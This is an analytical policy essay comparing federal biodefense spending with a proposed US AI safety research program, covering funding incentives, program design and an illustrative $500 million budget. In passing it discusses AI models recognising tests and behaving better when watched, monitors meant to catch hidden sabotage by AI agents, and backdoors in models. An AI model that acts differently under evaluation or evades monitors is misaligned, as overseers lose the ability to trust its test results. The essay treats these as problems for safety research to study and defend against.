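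Companies also can't collect most of the benefits of preventing a disaster. Suppose $50 million of safety work would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $100 million to society. A company can lose no more than it owns, so if it is worth $50 billion, the work protects only $5 million of its value. Unless the company has other reasons to do the work, it will rationally decline. The lone-buyer problem with smallpox drugs was different, but it also led to too little private investment.

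Both fields also have few suppliers. Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced models, and few people outside them know how to test these models. Kratsios told lawmakers that such experts can easily earn more in the private sector. A government that paid a leading developer to make its own models safer would have no competing supplier to compare it with, just as HHS had none when Emergent was the only seller of anthrax vaccine.

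The evidence in both fields is often indirect. The Animal Rule relies on tests in rabbits and monkeys. Similarly, AI researchers study small or older models, or put a model in a staged scenario, and infer how a stronger one would behave in real use. Results from one model may not apply to the next.

### Where biodefense is a poor guide

The most important difference is that AI developers create much of the risk. The government can require a company that sells an AI model to test it, open it to inspectors or pay for research, but HHS could not make terrorists pay for the anthrax vaccine. The government also depends much more on cooperation from those who create the risk. The center can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer provides access, whereas HHS could stockpile a smallpox drug without help from anyone who might spread smallpox. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed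 a description of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

This difference is smaller when a company releases a model for anyone to download, because the developer can no longer withdraw it or monitor its use. Someone who misuses it is then in much the same position as a terrorist with a stolen pathogen.

Developers also have good reason to do some safety work without a subsidy, because customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or leaks their data. BARDA saw a similar pattern, with larger companies more willing to develop antibiotics that hospitals would also buy. The shortage is likely to be worst in work that makes no difference customers would notice, such as testing whether a model would deceive its developers in some rare situation.

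AI safety methods can also become outdated within months. A safeguard built for one model may fail on its successor, whereas a stored vaccine can still work against the same germ after three or four years. IFP expects that tests, once built, could last many years without major changes, which seems optimistic. IFP itself says the president prepared the fiscal 2027 request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, and those models had made the request outdated before Congress acted on it.

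A flat budget is a poor fit for such a fast-growing field. If spending on AI doubled every year, the bill's $20 million would be 1/32 as large relative to that spending in 2032 as in 2027. If a rule instead set aside a share of computing power for safety, the amount would grow with the industry. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a 5 percent safety share does too.

Researchers can test an AI model thousands of times a day, which they could not do with an anthrax vaccine in people. But models sometimes detect a test and generate text suggesting that they are being tested.

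If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, a researcher can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3 percent of the time in similar conditions. But if the model recognized 900 of those tests, and it behaves differently when it recognizes a test, only the other 100 count as evidence, and the upper limit rises to about 3 percent. A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior, but researchers have to rule out a change, which they didn't have to do in biodefense studies on rabbits.

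### Who should pay?

IFP and Obernolte want taxpayers to pay for a larger center. Their case is strong for independent testing, because developers have a stake in the results of tests on their own models. The government also needs answers that companies have little reason to provide, such as whether a foreign model contains a hidden backdoor. IFP notes that the $84 million center it proposes would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter jet.

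The case for subsidizing research inside profitable AI companies is weaker, because they would have done some of it anyway. If a company would have paid for 70 percent of the work itself, a $100 million subsidy adds only $30 million of safety research. This was less of a problem when biodefense programs funded smallpox drugs, which companies had less commercial reason to develop than blood pressure drugs.

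Another view is that developers should pay, since they create the risk and profit from the models. Gan cites two proposals of this kind. Bengio and colleagues (2024) call for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that developers reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see.

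Requiring companies to pay for safety research does not settle who loses out. In Gan's model, a developer starts by using 50 percent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Extra safety research has to take computing power from one of the other two uses. If it comes from serving customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs the period in which people use each dangerous model and makes customers wait longer for better ones.

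If customers would get more than 63.5 percent of all computing power once capability research was finished, it is cheaper to take the extra safety computing from them. Below that share, some should come from capability research too, though the threshold changes with the assumptions. At least 73 percent of one leading developer's computing costs are for uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. Gan finds that if capability research is that large a share, it is the cheaper source even when customers could use all the computing power it frees.

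Spending early also works better in the model, because safety knowledge gained at the start lowers the danger from every later AI system. Doing most of the extra safety work at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less pessimistic case, while customers lose about two months' worth of services. These figures depend on the assumed danger and on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. The argument for spending early is more persuasive than the percentages, though it would fail if research on today's AI systems were useless for later ones.

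Companies could meet a spending requirement partly by relabeling existing work, as NIAID did with its biodefense budget. A domestic rule also wouldn't bind foreign competitors. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a different requirement. Leading developers would have to hire a private auditor licensed by the center, but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Transformer reports that the draft stalled, largely because it would also override state AI laws.

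A tax on AI chips could combine the two approaches, with developers paying and the government choosing the research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones raised this possibility in 2025. The tax would avoid the relabeling problem, but it would give control of the money to officials who may know less about the models than the companies do.

Others would spend more on helping society withstand AI's harms. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call this resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. It might mean repairing vulnerable software, or setting up the alert network the administration has planned, in which banks and utilities would report AI-assisted attacks so that others could protect themselves. IFP reports that weeks after Mythos was released, the federal agency responsible for protecting critical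 infrastructure still had no access to it.

Resilience works against any model, including foreign and freely downloadable ones, much as masks work against germs that nobody has identified. It also doesn't depend on developers being honest. But it offers little protection if people lose control of AI, and the need for it keeps growing as models improve. It works better alongside testing than as a replacement for it.

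### When safety work makes AI more powerful

Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is probably the best-known safety technique to have had this effect. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. The bird flu experiments involved a similar trade-off.

Whether such work is worthwhile depends on how much it speeds up AI development. Suppose it cuts the danger of a model at any given level of capability by a fraction *f*, but brings each new level forward by *m* months. Other safety research would have cut the danger by a fraction *g* in each of those months. The work makes the next model less dangerous when it arrives only if

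1 − *f* < (1 − *g*)ᵐ

If the technique cuts the danger by 10 percent and other research would have cut it by 2 percent a month, the technique reduces danger overall only if it speeds up development by less than about five months. The next model would be about 6 percent less dangerous with a two-month speedup and about 6 percent more dangerous with an eight-month one.

The speedup matters only relative to what would have happened anyway. If a rival was about to discover the same technique, the time lost may be only a few weeks. The formula also leaves out the danger that builds up while people use a model of a given capability. Faster progress shortens that period, which helps only if whatever comes next is safer.

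Some safety work, such as investigating an accident or checking whether a model would help someone make a weapon, rarely shows developers how to build a more capable model. There are exceptions, because developers can train models to do well on a difficult test. Research into how models work internally is harder to classify, since understanding a model may help people both control and improve it.

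This complicates any rule that makes developers spend a fixed share on safety. Gan finds that little is lost by committing to such a share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the research also advances capability. But a company required to spend 5 percent on safety would have an incentive to choose projects that also improve its products. Inspectors would find it hard to object, because many of those projects would be real safety research. Government grants could instead fund the work that companies have the least reason to choose.

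## How should a federal AI safety program be designed, given this record?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of federal spending on biodefense and on AI safety. The closest is Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, in which the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil recommends copying parts of the law behind the White House pandemic office, such as regular drills and close communication with the president. Wasil warns that scientists understand germs much better than AI models. He does not discuss research budgets. The design rules below are therefore inferences from the biodefense record, except those credited to a named proposal.

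### Who judges the threat, and how often?

DHS wrote its attack scenarios without probabilities, and HHS planned billions of dollars in purchases around them. An AI program should have its threats assessed by people who neither spend the program's money nor receive it, and they should publish a range of probabilities for each threat. They would need to work quickly, because research can be outdated by the time it shapes policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports an expert's remark that research shaping policy on AI and biology in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. HHS fell behind on a two-year schedule for revising its countermeasure plan, and AI threat assessments seem to need review at least once a year.

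In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a regular survey, perhaps yearly, in which independent experts and AI developers estimate the chance of particular disasters. Developers know the most about their own models, but under the proposal they would pay a fee based on the estimated risk, so they would want it to look small. The survey would therefore pay for answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 30 percent of respondents put the chance of a disaster above 1 percent, but respondents had predicted on average that only 15 percent would, that answer earns a positive score (the natural logarithm of 30/15, or 0.69) and the opposite answer earns a negative one (the logarithm of 70/85, or −0.19). People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so they can expect to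 score best by answering honestly, as long as most other people are honest too. Trout suggests that the government could also leave out a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

Even honest estimates of unprecedented events are guesses, so published ranges would mostly help with coarse decisions, such as dropping a threat that every expert puts below one in a million. The government could get better evidence from inside the companies, whereas DHS could never interview the terrorists it was trying to assess. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends resident inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, and regular interviews with developers' employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce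 the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But other developers may refuse, so Congress would probably have to require access.

### Which results could the government buy?

Under the VaxGen contract, the government promised to pay for a vaccine that nobody yet knew how to keep stable. Grants suit that stage of research better. The Center for Global Development says pull funding works when the funder knows what it needs but not who can best supply it. Its main example is a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries, which five governments and the Gates Foundation launched in 2009. By 2020 those vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Companies already made a pneumococcal vaccine for rich countries, so much of the science was settled. The Belfer Center adds that such commitments work best when developers understand the technical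 milestones and several are competing.

Most research on making AI systems do what people intend does not meet those conditions. Nobody can write a purchase contract for a model that will never deceive its users, because nobody knows how to confirm that a model meets that requirement. *AI safety prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is pessimistic about prizes for this kind of research but suggests that a buyer could specify hardware for checking how companies use AI chips, such as a device that lets a data center run existing models but not train new ones.

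The table gives four results that a government might be able to specify. The tests are illustrations.

| Result | Possible test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A security standard | Hired attackers fail to steal a decoy model in six months | A foreign government may have better attackers |
| A detection rate | A monitor catches 95% of hidden sabotage attempts and flags few harmless actions | Real sabotage may look different |
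| A verified test method | Three separate teams use it and find the same planted flaws | Models may recognize the test |
| A chip-checking device | A prototype meets limits on cost and resists tampering | Owners may move work to other chips |

A contract for a detector has to limit both false alarms and missed cases. DHS never set such limits for BioWatch. Suppose one in 100,000 actions by AI agents is sabotage, and a monitor catches 95 percent of it but flags 1 percent of harmless actions. About one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If the monitor flagged only one harmless action in 10,000, about one alarm in 12 would be real, and people could investigate them all.

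The buyer can check a monitor's detection rate with fairly few cases. If a monitor catches all of 59 hidden cases, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that it would catch at least 95 percent of similar cases, because a worse monitor would catch all 59 less than 5 percent of the time. Sellers will design their products to pass whatever test the contract names, so the buyer should keep the cases secret and change them for each round.

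*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) also recommends choosing the payment method by how mature the technology is. Basic research would get small, fast grants, and purchase commitments would go to problems with clear technical milestones, such as securing the large computing clusters that train AI models.

### Checking maturity before a large award

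HHS had no formal way to judge how close VaxGen was to a finished vaccine. An AI program should ask outside reviewers to list the unfinished work and estimate the chance of success before it makes any award above, say, $20 million. The reviewers could use a scale like the readiness levels HHS later adopted. A method would start near the bottom once it worked on one small model in its inventor's laboratory. It would move up when a second team reproduced the result on several current models, and again when it held up against people trying to defeat it. It would reach the top only after a developer had relied on it for a model in public use.

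An AI method could go out of date during review. HHS also thought it could not wait in 2004, but buying early did not produce a vaccine any sooner. The program could limit each review to 30 days and exempt small awards from review, since a failed small award costs little. Kraprayoon reports that an earlier fast-grant program at the National Science Foundation linked more than 10 percent of its projects to transformative results.

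### Several suppliers and shared methods

HHS had no other supplier when Emergent was the only licensed maker of anthrax vaccine. An AI program should fund at least two teams for each important problem and secure the right to use what they produce. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium led by the NSF and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. Companies would contribute computing time and access to their models. They would keep the commercial rights to the results, and the government could use the results for any government purpose.

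Those terms would stop a company from charging the government twice for the same method, but they would not let a university or a rival developer use it. The program should require publication of most safety methods, because copying a method costs almost nothing. A developer can train its model to pass a published test, so the program could publish how a test works and keep the questions secret.

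Grants cannot create more companies with leading models, which limits how much competition is possible. Giving universities computing time would at least let more people do the research. The National AI Research Resource is a pilot program that does this, and in June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 to write it into law, Roll Call reported.

### Money that lasts, and outsiders who check it

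Congress moved about 41 percent of BioShield's ten-year fund to other uses, which made companies doubt the government's commitment. An AI program should get five years of money in advance, with an expiry date. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a five-year authorization for the larger AI center it proposes, with a GAO review in the third year and a National Academies study of the center's scientific quality. But Congress can provide less than it authorizes, as it did with BioShield, so the program would also need an advance appropriation.

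A long commitment could also keep funding methods that don't work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Congress could fix the program's total funding but let its director move up to a quarter of it between purposes each year.

Outside evaluators should start work in the first year, before the spending changes what they need to measure. DHS ran BioWatch for 12 years without deciding how sensitive a sampler had to be. The program could also fund the best proposals, reject the worst and hold a lottery for those near the cutoff. Comparing what the winners and losers later achieve would be a cheap way to show what the grants added, which is hard to establish for NIAID's biodefense grants.

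Evaluators can also judge a program too soon, and biodefense looked less productive after five years than it turned out to be. They should therefore state in advance how many successes they expect. If 40 projects each have a 10 percent chance of producing a usable method within three years, the program should expect about four successes. The chance of none is only 1.5 percent, so that result would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high. Two or fewer would happen 22 percent of the time and would be weak evidence of that. Congress should also require the program to publish its results, because the Commerce Department's AI testing center has stopped publishing its assessments.

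### Limits on work that adds danger

The number of registered level 3 laboratories more than tripled between 2004 and 2008, and no agency knew how many the country needed. In AI, the comparable risk is having more copies of powerful models. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants its center to have a highly secure computing site, cut off from outside networks, to host models. It thinks 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough. One such site is easier to defend than ten, so grantees should bring their sensitive work there instead of building their own.

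Reviewers should also consider whether a project would speed up gains in model capabilities, and by how much. Such controls can take money from research. In biodefense, many researchers reported spending research money on security upgrades. The program could limit that cost by reviewing only projects that train large new models or build attack tools.

### General tools and single threats

BARDA's mRNA contracts helped against a virus that nobody had listed, and the smallpox vaccine was useful when a related virus spread. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that an AI tool could one day design an organism that is not among the 63 entries on the federal list. An AI center that tests only for listed dangers, such as help with making weapons, would also miss new ones.

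Most of the money should therefore go to abilities that work against many threats, such as testing an unfamiliar model within days, monitoring AI agents and repairing vulnerable software. A smaller share should go to a few severe threats that experts already understand, including AI models that help people make biological weapons. General abilities can decay unnoticed, as they did at the three vaccine factories that had almost nothing to make. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular emergency drills. In one drill, the program could give testers a new model with a hidden flaw and measure how many days they take to find it.

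### Why ten similar tests may be little better than three

Safety methods can fail for the same reason, as vaccine candidates can. One such reason is that models recognize when they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common.

Suppose each method catches dangerous behavior 60 percent of the time when nothing undermines it. As with vaccine candidates, the chance that at least one of *n* independent methods succeeds is 1 − 0.4ⁿ. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the model recognizes tests and behaves well in all of them, the chance of catching dangerous behavior falls to 0.7 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ). The last column shows the result of splitting the money between tests before release and monitors of real use, with a separate 30 percent chance that all the monitors fail together.

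| Methods | Independent failures | All tests, one shared weakness | Half tests, half monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 66% |
| 4 | 97% | 68% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 70% | 91% |

For a program that already has four tests, a fifth would add about one percentage point of protection, while a first monitor would add about 13. The program could therefore pay several times as much for the monitor as for the test and still get more protection per dollar. But tests and monitors may fail together, since a model that can hide its behavior in a test may also hide it from a monitor. This is a reason to fund defenses that don't depend on interpreting the model's behavior correctly, such as limiting what an AI agent is allowed to do.

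### One way to spend $500 million a year

This budget applies the rules above. The amounts are judgments, anchored where possible to published estimates.

| Purpose | Yearly amount | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model testing | $100 million | Within the Federation of American Scientists' range of $67–155 million |
| Secure computing site | $45 million | Its $155–275 million setup estimate, spread over five years |
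| Small, fast research grants | $90 million | About 18 research areas at $10 million each over two years |
| Larger research programs | $80 million | Eight hard areas, with at least two teams in each |
| Reserve to pay for specified results | $60 million | Accumulates until someone meets the terms |
| Software repair, incident response and drills | $50 million | Useful against any model |
| Fellowships | $25 million | More people able to do the work |
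| Unassigned | $25 million | For threats that appear during the year |
| Outside evaluation | $15 million | 3 percent of the total |
| Threat assessment | $10 million | Yearly survey, interviews and forecasts |

The reserve would reach $300 million after five years, but the promise would attract much less private money. A company with a 30 percent chance of success that waits two years for payment and needs a 15 percent yearly return could justify spending about $68 million on development to win $300 million. With a 60 percent chance of success it could justify $136 million, which is another reason to limit such promises to results that companies know roughly how to achieve.

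The total is 50 times what Congress allowed the testing center in fiscal 2026, and no agency could spend that much well in its first year. Congress could start with $100 million, provide $250 million in the second year, and reach $500 million in the third. At $500 million, the program would still cost less than half of BARDA's 2026 development budget. It should pay for work that companies have little reason to do, since a single leading developer may already spend as much on its own safety research.

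### Where $10 million would matter most

The research lines in this budget draw on *Expert Survey* (2025), for which O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated each area from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning whether solving it would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. On the same scale, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave a score out of 25.

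| Research area | Importance | Progress for $10 million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

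The exact order of the areas means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if a fourth had given it a 3, it would have tied with the area in fifth place. The researchers also rated their own fields, which may have raised the scores. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as directional. Oversight of AI agents has the best support, with nine ratings on each question.

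Eight other areas scored high on importance but seemed too large for $10 million. Some involved security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware, and others involved understanding how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programs of two to five years for the security work. These eight areas are probably the survey's most useful finding for Congress, because private donors can more easily fund the smaller projects.

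### Matching funds, prizes and purchase commitments

Trout would use the fees on developers to match what companies give to safety research, through a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If three companies each give $1 million, the public fund adds $6 million, for a total of $9 million. If one company gives $3 million, the fund adds nothing. The formula favors research that many companies want, which a single company would probably underfund.

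Trout acknowledges the risk of collusion. There are only a few leading developers, so three could agree to support each other's favorite projects and collect $6 million for each. Companies are also unlikely to choose research that might show their products to be dangerous. Matching therefore suits shared technical problems better than independent testing, but it has the advantage that developers pay.

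In December 2025 Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill for Homeland Security prizes in interpretability (understanding how models work internally) and resistance to attack. The bill would authorize $10 million for fiscal 2026 through 2030, or about $2 million a year (congress.wiki, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, 2025). That is too little to pay for much research on advanced models, though it could test the approach. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, is a good example to follow. The organizers planted flaws in real software and scored teams on how many their AI systems found and fixed. An interpretability contest could similarly use models in which the organizers had secretly planted flaws.

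*Pulling on AI safety with money*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would go much further and commit billions of dollars in prizes. Investors would then finance promising teams in exchange for a share of the company, so public officials would not have to pick the teams. That is attractive, but a larger reward doesn't make a vague goal easier to judge. VaxGen also had investors, and its shares rose when it won the contract.

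### Large national projects

Some proposals would cost several times the $500 million budget. The Institute for Progress's Operation Patchlight, for example, would provide $2.4 billion in direct funding to use AI to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software. The case for spending large sums is stronger here than for most safety research, because outsiders can count the flaws that engineers repair. Hospitals and power grids also depend on software, so securing it would be useful even if AI risks turn out not to be severe.

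The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes spending several billion dollars to train very large models with no obvious commercial use, in order to learn about dangerous abilities years before companies find it profitable to build models that have them. But the government would have to create the dangerous models first, which conflicts with the rule on limiting such work. The proposal compared its budget with the cost of training GPT-4, estimated at no more than $200 million. Companies now spend so much more that several billion dollars may no longer buy a lead of years.

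Other writers object to the Manhattan Project as a model. Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, published an essay arguing that the project's secrecy weakened democratic institutions and public trust. Lawfare published an article arguing that the Apollo program is a better model because it involved more of society, though that article is about winning a race to build advanced AI, not safety.

Operation Warp Speed succeeded quickly, but AI safety isn't ready for a similar crash program because it has no agreed test that would show when a method has succeeded. Warp Speed's managers knew what a vaccine had to do, could measure success in trials of about 30,000 people, and had several candidates based on earlier research. AI safety also has several candidate methods, but the government would have to build the tests before a crash program could use them.

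### The case against a large federal program

Many AI safety advocates would put binding rules ahead of research money. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government set mandatory safety standards, require independent audits of advanced models and leave states free to go further. Senators were then discussing a legal "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A week later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence and creating a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

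These critics have a good point that the government can regulate AI developers but could never regulate bioterrorists. A research program could even delay regulation if Congress treated it as a substitute. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for the testing center. A company may well prefer a larger testing center to mandatory rules.

But rules depend on knowledge that somebody has to pay for. An auditor needs tests that models cannot easily recognize, and a court can judge whether precautions were reasonable only if somebody knows which ones work. The Institute for Progress also argues that a developer that spends enough to stop Chinese state hackers risks falling behind its competitors. A rule covering every American developer would remove much of that disadvantage, but they would still need better security technology, and foreign rivals could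 ignore the rule.

A second criticism is that the government is a poor manager for this work. Its testing center has no permanent director, and the center's staff reportedly answer informally to the White House. More money would not fix either problem and could attract contractors who lobby to keep the funding, as Emergent did. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests instead a federally funded research center sponsored by the Commerce Department. An outside organization normally runs such a center under contract. This could make hiring easier and put some distance between the testers and the White House, although the department would still control the contract.

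The money might also come from other science. Kraprayoon says agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to safety and security, which would be $35–70 million a year at the NSF alone. With federal research spending set to fall in 2027, that would mean cutting other AI projects. Microbiologists protested a similar tradeoff in 2005, but moving money away from other AI projects may do less harm, because some of them make AI more capable.

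The case for spending is strongest for independent testing, secure computing, threat assessment and outside evaluation, which together cost $170 million in the illustrative budget. Regulators would need all four even if Congress chose strict rules, and the results would help Congress decide whether the other $330 million was worth spending. The case is weakest for work that companies would do anyway or where nobody can tell whether it succeeded.
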